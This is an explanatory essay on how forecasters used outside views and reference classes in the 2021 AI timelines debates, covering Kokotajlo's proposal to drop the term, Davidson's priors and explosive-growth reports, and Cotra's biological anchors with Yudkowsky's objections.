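# The outside view and reference classes in the 2021 debates over AI timelines

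## What "outside view" means, and Kokotajlo's case for dropping the term

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some very high level of ability, usually given as probability distributions over dates. In 2021, two overlapping groups argued publicly about how to make them: the research staff of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and the writers around LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk, including its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Much of the argument was about the outside view, which means forecasting a case from the statistics of similar cases while ignoring its details. The opposite, the inside view, means forecasting a case from a picture of how it works. Nobody had ever built the kind of AI in question, so it was far from obvious which past cases, if any, were similar to it.

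The answer directly affected where Open Philanthropy put its money. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years at 10% or more. Without that belief, he wrote, the funder would probably still work on AI risk but would give it lower priority. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, the analyst behind the funder's best-known forecast, said it would shift money towards AI if someone could make a plausible case that the chance of transformative AI within ten to twenty years was in the tens of percent. It would also make more specific bets, since it could guess which institutions would build the technology. If the plausible window were 40 to 80 years off, slow investments such as work with high-school students would look better, because the people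 worth reaching would be those whose children might become AI researchers.

These forecasts often target either transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI is AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra makes this measurable by requiring that the world economy double every two and a half years, instead of about every 25 years as it does now. AGI is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and Davidson (2021), in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, adds "for no more money". Transformative AI is the looser target, since a system could lack many human abilities and still transform the economy.

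### Kahneman's curriculum team

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the distinction between the inside and outside views after an embarrassing experience of Kahneman's. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

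He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. Minutes earlier, he had given an estimate in the same range as everyone else's, without connecting it to what he knew about those other teams. The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and the book was never used.

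The other curriculum teams are the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the present one to base a forecast on. The base rate is the fraction of those cases in which the outcome occurred, here about 0.4 for giving up. Kahneman's advice is to start from the base rate and then adjust for what is special about the case, which for a below-average team meant adjusting for the worse. A prior is the probability a forecaster assigns before considering the specific evidence. It can come from a base rate, but also from a theory or a hunch.

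Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this case a fluke. He argues for the method on the general grounds that if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly, its record shows roughly where the answer lies. Experiments on planning provide better evidence, and LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* summarises some of them. In one, Japanese students expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, but finished one day before. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, their average answer was also one day before the deadline.

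Later writers went back to the definition of the outside view in Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). A forecaster taking the outside view relies on "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar" to the project and does not try to forecast the project's own history in detail.

### The reference class problem

Nobody on Kahneman's team disputed that other curriculum teams were the right comparison. AGI has no such obvious reference class, and the forecast depends heavily on which one the forecaster picks. Davidson classes AGI with ambitious technologies, which makes it look unlikely in any given decade but well short of impossible. If it is classed with failed predictions instead, the chance falls to almost nothing. A LessWrong user called taw did this with the "Singularity", roughly a runaway growth in machine intelligence, by grouping it with beliefs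 in the coming of a new world, which on taw's count had never come true. Comparing AGI to new intelligent species is less informative about when it will arrive than about what will happen to the species already here.

Estimates can still vary widely within one reference class. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected estimates of the risk from AI, rather than of when it will arrive, and those within a single class ranged from 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹ to 50%. The weighted arithmetic mean was 5.99% and the weighted geometric mean was 0.0141%, so the choice of average alone changes the result by a factor of more than 400.

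This dispute was old by 2021. In a 2005 mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant proposed a class for unprecedented events, made up of events that somebody had predicted while insisting that nothing else was like them. One could count how many came about and how long they took. The reply was that if the class is not immediately obvious, "you can't make one up and call that an 'outside view'". The economist Robin Hanson later argued that forecasts of the far future should rest on classes of similar cases, and compared the arrival of AI with the transitions to farming and to industry. Yudkowsky, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, pointed out that Hanson and taw had put the same event into different classes. He called this "reference class tennis", in which each side claims the outside view and neither has a way to persuade the other. He added that in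 the planning experiments the new case was nearly identical to the old ones, since one year's Christmas shopping is much like the last. Hanson's own position was milder than the one under attack. In *Parsing The Parable*, he denied that his was the only or the best outside view, and held that inside and outside views are usually of about equal value.

### Kokotajlo's two lists

In June 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, argued that the term had developed problems beyond being contestable. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo 2021) opens with a remark he had heard, that no one has ever seen an AGI takeoff (the rapid rise of AI past human level), so any attempt to understand one must use outside-view considerations. He thought this was exactly backwards, because a forecaster would need past takeoffs to use the outside view. One commenter defended the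 remark, arguing that without examples you lack a good model too. Kokotajlo replied that models often work in completely new cases, and that engineers did not reach the Moon by using reference classes.

From memory of hundreds of conversations he drew up two lists of what people meant. Under "outside view" he had heard:

- reference class forecasting;
- trend extrapolation, such as projecting world output forward until it implies AGI;
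- averaging several methods with weights chosen by intuition;
- correcting for a suspected bias;
- deferring to large groups, such as surveyed experts or markets;
- the "anti-weirdness heuristic", or marking a claim down because it sounds like science fiction;
- priors, including priors that come from raw intuition.

The "inside view" list includes detailed causal models, but also any model at all, subject expertise, and intuitions formed by imagining a scenario in detail. Several methods appear on both lists in slightly different forms. Deferring to many people counts as an outside view, while deferring to a trusted few counts as an inside view. Extrapolating a trend is an outside view unless the forecaster gives a reason for choosing that trend, which makes it an inside view. Cotra's forecast, which estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI from comparisons with biology,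 appears on both lists by name. Kokotajlo finds this understandable, because the forecast is an inside view compared with a plain extrapolation of economic growth and an outside view compared with deferring to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

Kokotajlo guessed, without counting, that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class. Some readers did not share this impression, including a LessWrong commenter who had only ever understood the term to mean reference class forecasting or trend extrapolation.

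Kokotajlo's most practical complaint is that listeners cannot tell from the term how the speaker reached a judgment. When people told him that something was unlikely "on the outside view", he would ask what they meant. Sometimes they had a reference class and a dataset, as Davidson does, but sometimes they just found the idea weird.

He also objects to a recipe that he had seen others follow and had followed himself, which is to take some outside views, add some inside views if you feel you are an expert, and combine them using intuitive weights. People credited this to Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments had identified unusually accurate "superforecasters". A commenter objected that this sounds much like Tetlock's advice to start with the outside view and then adjust with the inside view. Kokotajlo replied that Tetlock tells everyone to adjust, not only experts,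 whose inside views had a poor record in his research. Tetlock's full procedure is also more disciplined. The forecaster breaks the question into parts, looks for reference classes for them, adjusts cautiously, seeks out other perspectives, and repeats all this before combining anything. The two recipes differ modestly if "outside view" means reference classes, but widely if the term also covers a feeling that something sounds strange, because no tournament result supports starting from such a feeling.

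The complaint with most force, to my reading of the exchange aside, is about borrowed credit.

Studies show that reference classes can correct people's biases, and people extend the credibility of those studies to the other methods they call "outside view." Kokotajlo gives the example of someone who says "there's a bias towards X, so in accordance with the outside view" and then shifts an estimate away from X. This person hasn't looked for biases that push the other way and chooses the size of the shift by intuition, whereas the original research used a reference class to make the correction.

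### The replacement terms, and Yudkowsky's correction

Kokotajlo wants to keep the methods, even the anti-weirdness heuristic, and drop the two labels. Suppose someone says, "On the outside view, AGI before 2040 is unlikely." In his vocabulary that could become any of these:

- *Reference class forecasting:* "Few technologies this ambitious arrived within a century of the first serious attempt, so AGI before 2040 is unlikely."
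- *Deference:* "Most of the experts I trust expect AGI after 2040, and I am deferring to them."
- *Anti-weirdness heuristic:* "AGI before 2040 sounds like science fiction, and I discount claims that sound like that."

A critic would answer the first by asking for the list of technologies, the second by asking how well those experts have forecast before, and the third by naming strange-sounding claims that came true. The original sentence is too vague to challenge in these ways.

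Yudkowsky doubted that new words would be enough. He predicted that people would relabel whatever they were doing as "reference class forecasting" and go on choosing the class that gave the answer they wanted. He proposed calling the method analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Kokotajlo accepted the point and amended the post, adding analogy as a separate entry with lower standards, where the sample can be small and the likeness weak. By Yudkowsky's test, most of the classes proposed for AGI are probably analogies. Another commenter thought the difference was a matter of degree, since even treating 2021 as a year like the previous ten is a judgment. That seems right, but the judgment is far easier for Christmas shopping than for AGI, and a forecaster who applies the test at least has to consider it. Kokotajlo defended the new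 wording on the grounds that "reference class" prompts people to ask which class is being used and why.

### Objections to the taboo

A reviewer on LessWrong granted that the post was well written but rejected its main point, observing that people misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism" all the time and the concepts survive. The LessWrong essay that introduced tabooing a word also treated it as a temporary exercise, in which you do without the word for a while to recall why you wanted the concept, whereas Kokotajlo had recommended giving up "outside view" permanently. The reviewer proposed only asking speakers, and oneself, to be more specific, and reported that "taboo the outside view" had become a catchphrase that tended to make conversations worse. Kokotajlo called the moderate version sensible but stood by his own. He answered that a vague label is worth keeping only if it marks a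 useful category and people broadly agree on what it covers, and he doubted both. He conceded that the effect on conversations was an open question and suggested a poll.

Another commenter thought the lists reflected a real distinction, with outside methods relying on patterns and inside methods on mechanisms. This is the best case for keeping the words, and it fits the clearest examples, since a base rate is a pattern and a model of how computing power drives AI progress describes a mechanism. But it does not fit the lists as people use them, because deferring to a few trusted friends counts as inside and involves no mechanism. The commenter did not claim that either category was better or had science behind it, so most of Kokotajlo's complaint does not apply to this version of the distinction.

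The longest exchange took place on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. One commenter called tabooing the term a linguistic solution to a methodological disagreement, and argued that if people rely too much on outside views, critics should say so. The commenter also thought most of the methods on Kokotajlo's list were statistical reasoning of some kind. In the commenter's view, even the anti-weirdness heuristic has a reference class (weird-sounding claims) and works well for judging a stranger's flyer about a secret cancer cure.

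The same commenter gave a case where people had neglected an outside view. Some had argued that timelines were short because AI had just reached "insect-level intelligence" at about the time computers reached insect-level power. But Hans Moravec had drawn a similar comparison in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and Nick Bostrom had written in 1998 that machines reached that level in the 1970s, so people evidently form such impressions easily. A third participant replied that Bostrom's line read like a quip and so perhaps did not belong in the reference class, which returned the discussion to the reference class problem.

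Kokotajlo answered that he objected to lumping the methods together, not to the methods themselves. He said he would have written a very different post if his point had been that one list was overrated and the other underrated. He asked what evidence showed that people neglect the whole outside list, as opposed to reference classes in the strict sense. Both he and the objector disliked the prospect of a debate over whether outside or inside views are better in general, and the objector agreed that anyone examining a particular forecast should name the method. By the end, they disagreed only about whether the loose term does harm in casual use, and each had only personal experience to offer as evidence.

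The terms remain in use. LessWrong and the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* page both record the proposal to avoid them but still use them as titles. Writers also still cite the post. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* linked to it in January 2026, and *P(doom) is a Dumb Meme* did so in June.

Kokotajlo has kept to his own rule. On 31 December 2025 his forecasting group published an update of its timelines model, which projects when AI will automate coding and then AI research. The update sorts ways of forecasting AGI under plain names: intuition informed by arguments, extrapolation of revenue, extrapolation of computing power with the brain as a yardstick, and extrapolation of benchmark scores. In it, Kokotajlo calls the model "gearsy", meaning that its moving parts are explicit, and says that some people might call it "inside-viewy" but he dislikes the term. He reported both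 his intuitive date for automated coding and the model's later one, and said he was mostly going with the model.

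## Davidson's 2021 reports: a prior for AGI and a case for explosive growth

Kokotajlo did not object to the work of Tom Davidson, an Open Philanthropy analyst who used real reference classes and named them. Davidson published two long reports in 2021. In March he used the record of other ambitious projects to estimate the chance of AGI by various dates, and in June he asked whether AI could make the world economy grow ten times faster.

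### Counting failures since 1956

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power went into AI, and that AGI does not exist yet, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036. Karnofsky estimated in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, so the answer is also a rough check on that estimate.

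In the simplest version of the model, every calendar year is a trial with the same chance of producing AGI. Nobody knows what that chance is. The isolated person starts with a guess, the first-trial probability *f*, and lowers it after every failure. If *f* is 1/300, it is as though they had already watched 300 trials before 1956 and seen one succeed. Davidson calls the imaginary success a "virtual success" and mostly uses one of them. Real failures then join the imaginary ones, so after *n* failures the chance of success in the next trial is

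1 / (1/*f* + *n*).

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. With *f* = 1/300, the chance of AGI in 2021 is therefore 1/364. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 through 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the same formula with *f* = 1/2 to ask how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 − 65/81, or about 20%, for AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks this is far too high, because the rule implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, and the ten-year chance rises to 99% if each trial is a month instead of a year. Davidson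 avoids this by choosing a believable chance of success over several decades and calculating *f* from it, so that a shorter trial gets a smaller *f*.

The result depends mostly on *f*. An *f* of 1/100 gives an 8.9% probability of AGI by 2036, and an *f* of 1/1000 gives 1.5%. The other inputs matter much less when *f* is small. Using half a virtual success changes 4.2% to 3.6%, and starting the count in 2000 changes it to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.2%, but technology hardly advanced in most of those years. When Davidson counts each ancient year as a small fraction of a modern one, the figure rises to about 3%.

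### Where the 1/300 comes from

Davidson uses four reference classes to choose *f*:

| Reference class | Figure for *f* | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
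| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the ambitious technologies, Davidson lists 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so he gives a conservative estimate of 1/300, or a 25% chance within a century. He uses the technologies of 2020 as a sanity check. He supposes that researchers were pursuing ten transformative technologies and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive per decade, so a method that gave each one a high chance would predict implausibly many. The figure for transformative technologies assumes that history contains two such events. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least.

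Davidson calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and says a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. His preferred range for *f* is 1/1000 to 1/100. Readers who disagree with the 1/300 can see how he arrived at it and substitute another value.

Across the whole range, the model's 64 failures greatly lower the probability of AGI only for someone who started out very optimistic. They cut Laplace's 1/2 to 1/66, but 1/1000 only to 1/1064. This weakens the common argument that AI researchers have failed for decades and so will probably go on failing. Davidson infers that anyone who puts AGI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years, and the record of failure adds little to that belief.

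### Researchers and computation as trials

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should perhaps count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. So Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He sets the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as before. AI has grown faster, at around 11% a year judging by the number of papers, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years, meaning years of 4.3% growth. Counted in ordinary years, the field has failed about 160 times instead of 64, but it will also make about 40 more attempts by 2036 instead of 16. The extra attempts outweigh the extra failures, so the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

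The estimate rises further when a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. The price of computation fell by eleven orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected it to fall by two more by 2036. He also expected developers to spend more. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the largest of 2020, cost around $4.6 million to train, and he considered budgets of $100 million and $100 billion for 2036. His central estimate with these trials is 15%, partly because some versions count trials only from the point when computers became powerful enough to compare with a brain, which excludes most of the past failures.

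Davidson chose the initial weights for the final forecast by intuition: 30% for each kind of trial and 10% for AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that made AGI before 2020 likely. The resulting probability of AGI is about 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100. His low-end inputs (an *f* of 1/1000, no trials based on computation, and a 20% chance that AGI is impossible) give 1% and 5% for the same years. His high-end inputs give 18% and 35%.

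### Does "the first trial" mean anything?

A LessWrong commenter objected to *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2022 guide to the model from the research group Epoch AI, arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a first trial, let alone to give it a probability that also applies to all the later ones. For any particular invention, the commenter argued, the chance of success stays near zero until the prerequisites are in place, and then success quickly becomes almost inevitable.

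Another commenter answered with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of plant materials as filaments for his light bulb, each with about the same chance of working. The objector replied that these tests were only the last stage of the invention. Inventors had been making incandescent bulbs for decades before Edison, and the ancient Greeks could not have made one in centuries of trying. I think the objector is right about the history, since a constant chance of success describes Edison's tests far better than it describes the invention of electric light.

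This problem affects the forecast less than it seems to, because Davidson derives *f* from an assumed chance of success over 50 or 100 years, not from a study of first attempts. He also tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so the chance of success starts near zero, rises, and then slowly falls. With the chance of success in the first century held fixed, the 4.2% estimate for 2036 becomes 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. The estimate stays this high because the isolated person does not know how many achievements are already complete, and only one may be left. This version is therefore unsuitable for anyone who knows roughly what remains.

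Robin Hanson, who reviewed the report, had a related worry. If the true distribution is concentrated around some future date, a curve that starts at its peak and declines will be most wrong about the early years, which a forecast for 2036 depends on.

### Using the prior in 2026

Davidson says the method is of little use when the evidence it leaves out is reliable and informative. For example, base rates are a poor way to forecast the next iPhone's release once Apple has announced the date. In 2021 he thought his near-term figures were too high because they left out evidence that the best AI systems were far from AGI. By 2026 AI has advanced so much that the same kind of evidence suggests they were too low.

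Davidson's model cannot take rapid progress in AI into account. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. In the simple calendar version, the estimate falls from 4.2% to 2.6% by the end of 2026, because six more years have passed without AGI and six fewer remain. The estimate therefore fell throughout a period of very rapid progress.

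The 2.6% figure is only a starting point. Suppose someone thinks that AI as capable as today's is twenty times likelier in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 than in one where it doesn't. Updating 2.6% on that evidence gives about 35%. Almost all of the disagreement is then about the factor of twenty, which the reference classes don't help estimate.

### Two histories of economic growth

The June report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), began as a check on Cotra's forecast, which gave transformative AI a chance of about 80% by 2100. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, so her forecast would have to be wrong if economists had good reason to expect growth of 3% a year for the rest of the century. Davidson therefore asked how likely "explosive growth" is, meaning growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product (the output of the whole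 world economy), which is about the pace Cotra's definition requires.

The historical record supports two conflicting forecasts. Income per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and if that trend continues, growth will not become explosive. Over the past 10,000 years, though, growth has sped up. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Extending that pattern puts 30% annual growth a few decades away.

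This is the reference class problem again, applied to periods of history. The recent data are much better, and they come from an economy like the present one. But they include no change in the growth regime, which is the event in question. Davidson gives more weight to the last 150 years for near-term forecasts and shifts weight toward the last 10,000 as the forecasts reach further ahead.

The choice of reference class may also have influenced the experts. In the survey Davidson found, every economist was 90% confident that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. The organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but none from earlier.

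### The loop from output to people to ideas

Davidson looks for a mechanism that would explain both histories. For most of the past, more output meant more food, which meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Ideas matter especially because any number of people can use the same one. Doubling the workers and factories can double output, and doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it.

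David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, built a model of this acceleration. Its core is an equation for world output *Y*:

d*Y*/d*t* = *sY*¹⁺ᵇ

Dividing by *Y* shows that the growth rate is *sY*ᵇ. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *b* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite period, and output reaches infinity on a definite date. If the current growth rate is *g*, that date is 1/(*bg*) years away. With *b* = 0.5 and growth of 3%, for example, the first doubling takes about 20 years, the second 14 and the third 10, and output reaches infinity after about 67 years.

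The curve, fitted to data going back to 10,000 BC, reaches infinity by 2047. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Davidson thinks the equation would stop applying before output became infinite, for instance when the economy reached physical limits, but could still be informative up to that point.

A more serious problem is that the curve already overestimated growth. It implied a rate of about 7% a year by the time Davidson wrote, but the actual rate over the previous two decades was about 3.5%. When he adjusted the model to start from the actual rate, the predicted date of explosive growth moved about 40 years later.

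He thinks the loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer without increasing the population. On this account, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and it did. Growth should also slow this century, because steady growth has depended on a growing number of researchers and the population is levelling off. In his summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson estimates a roughly 40% chance of such stagnation, with the economy doubling only about every 50 years by 2100.

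The evidence for the loop is suggestive at best. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were cut off from each other for some 10,000 years and found that their technology in 1500 ranked in exactly the order of their initial populations. That order had a 1 in 120 chance of arising by luck, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in much besides population. Roodman's model also does not fit the speed of the Industrial Revolution well. Many economists think growth jumped once, around that time, without a long acceleration beforehand. The ancient data are too poor to settle whether growth had been accelerating.

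### How AI could restart it

If AI systems could do any job a person can, society could turn output directly into more workers by building more AI systems. The old loop would run again, with AI systems in place of people.

Davidson reaches the same result from ordinary growth models and illustrates it with laptops. A billion new laptops would make many workers more productive, but once there were ten billion, another billion would add very little because nobody would be free to use them. AI that could use the laptops as well as a person would remove that limit. In many standard models, growth becomes explosive once machines can replace workers this thoroughly, even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

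Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more. He multiplied a chance of at least 30% that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time by a chance of at least one in three that it then causes explosive growth. His central estimate was about 25% in the summary and about 30% in the full report. The March model alone would have given only about 20% for AGI by 2100, so the June figure relies on Cotra's forecast and on surveys of AI researchers.

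### Benjamin Jones's doubts

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed the report and thought 30% growth very unlikely. He first objected that the ratio of modern to ancient growth depends on the estimate of ancient growth. A rise from 0.3% to 3% is tenfold, but if ancient growth was really 0.03%, the rise is a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. He argued that history securely shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3% growth. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls 30% impossible, but it doesn't show that growth rises in multiples of ten.

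Jones's main objection was that bottlenecks could limit growth, because the things people cannot yet do cheaply come to dominate the economy. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Because farming became so productive, food became cheap, and agriculture shrank from about half of the American economy to a couple of percent. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up overall growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster. Research has bottlenecks too, since an AI system with a new theory of physics might have to wait years for someone to build the experiment to test it.

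Davidson replied that incomes could rise a long way before such limits applied. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, against a world average of about $10,000, so bringing everyone to that level would multiply output by 100. Doing so in 18 years would require growth of about 30% a year. But much of what the rich buy is scarce land and other people's time, so the example works only if AI can supply the labour. Davidson and Jones disagree mostly about how complete automation would be. Jones expects important tasks to remain unautomated, and in the models a few essential ones are enough to hold growth down.

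### Output as a late signal

A different objection is that economic output is the wrong thing to watch, because AI could change who holds power, or speed up weapons research, before it had much effect on the economy. A forecaster who waited for growth to accelerate might then notice too late. Measured output can also lag behind technology. Davidson cites work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggesting that economic effects trail the leading edge by decades and that national statistics may understate them. The absence of explosive growth is therefore only weak evidence that AI hasn't transformed the world, even though explosive growth would be strong evidence that it had.

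The economist William Nordhaus had run seven tests for approaching explosive growth on American data up to 2014. Five were negative, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100. This lack of early signs lowered Davidson's estimate of the chance of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed it for the second half of the century. He expected signs to appear first in the economic value of machine learning, later in broad measures such as wages and productivity, and last in output itself.

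World output has continued to grow at roughly 3% a year through 2025 and 2026. This is further evidence against using Roodman's curve alone as a forecast. It is much weaker evidence against Davidson's conditional claim, because AI has not yet replaced workers across most of the economy. That claim would be in doubt if growth stayed at 3% after AI could do nearly every job and firms had had time to adopt it.

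## Yudkowsky's objections to the biological anchors model, and the replies

Davidson's estimate of explosive growth relied partly on Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked in December 2021. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra asks how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the algorithms of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much. She measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3 had taken roughly 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew the figure for transformative AI, so she based her guesses on biology.

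### Six biological anchors

A biological anchor is a quantity of computation found in nature that might be close to what AI developers will need. The simplest is the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime. Cotra estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplies this by about 1,000, partly because AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. For example, AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had trained on the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes.

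The largest anchor is evolution. Animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra supposes that the typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode worm, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three more anchors treat the future system as a very large neural network. It would run on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the figure for the brain, and have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Trends in existing networks suggest how many training examples it would need. The computation for training is then

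FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle term is the "effective horizon length", meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word of a text and years for learning to run a business. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and used three ranges. The shortest has a median of 32 seconds, and with about 3 × 10¹³ examples the product is roughly 10³¹ FLOP. The genome anchor keeps a horizon of years but replaces the parameter count with the 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes of the human genome, so the system needs far fewer examples.

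| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (days to years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

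Cotra set the weights by her own judgment. The lifetime figure is 10²⁸ rather than 10²⁷ because she gave less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that someone would have built the system if that much were enough.

Cotra lowers the compute requirement for later years as algorithms improve, halving it every two to three years, and raises the amount of compute developers can afford as chips get cheaper and spending grows. She puts the chance that a large enough training run is affordable at 10% by 2031 and 50% by about 2052.

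### The quantities without a graph

Yudkowsky (2021) wrote his attack, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, as a dialogue between himself, an imaginary "OpenPhil", and other characters. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI would require at each level of knowledge, and that only the first has a usable graph.

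Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing today's minimum. Guessing the minimum in five different ways and putting wide margins around each guess would not help.

The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the comments that a forecaster should model all the inputs but give computation the most attention. The computation used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while human labour had grown by only a few. More computation also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. A commenter objected that even a constant number of researchers keeps adding to knowledge, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge. Shulman answered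 that some evidence, such as tests of old software on new machines, separates the effects of hardware from those of knowledge, and that it tends to show a larger contribution from hardware.

This is a good reason to model computation carefully, but the estimate of how much computation AGI needs still has to come from the anchors.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky likens predicting AGI's arrival from the brain's computation to predicting it from the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. Nobody infers that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, he points out, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that the comparison of computation only seems more reasonable because people know less about how brains compute. For example, neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain must do in parallel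 what a chip could do in rapid sequence, perhaps with far fewer operations in total.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, had briefly compared some inventions with their natural counterparts. He found that the inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. These comparisons are a real reference class, though a rough one, and they are one reason Cotra multiplied the lifetime anchor by 1,000.

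There is also more reason to measure computation than power consumption. Developers had seen their systems improve steadily as they used more computation in training, and electricity matters to training only because it powers the computation. But this doesn't show that the amount of computation a brain uses is close to the amount AGI needs, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the anchors themselves.

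### Would the estimate be too high?

Yudkowsky recalls that around 2006 somebody calculated that evolution had used some 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain, and concluded that AGI was far off. He thought the figure was absurdly high, because rerunning evolution is what you would do if you had no idea how to design a mind, and almost anything people learned would lead to a method that needed less computation. He thought this even though he did not foresee that gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its parameters in small steps, would become the standard method. He expects the same to happen to Cotra's neural-network estimates, because developers look for the method that needs the least computation, and over thirty years they would probably find one that she had not described.

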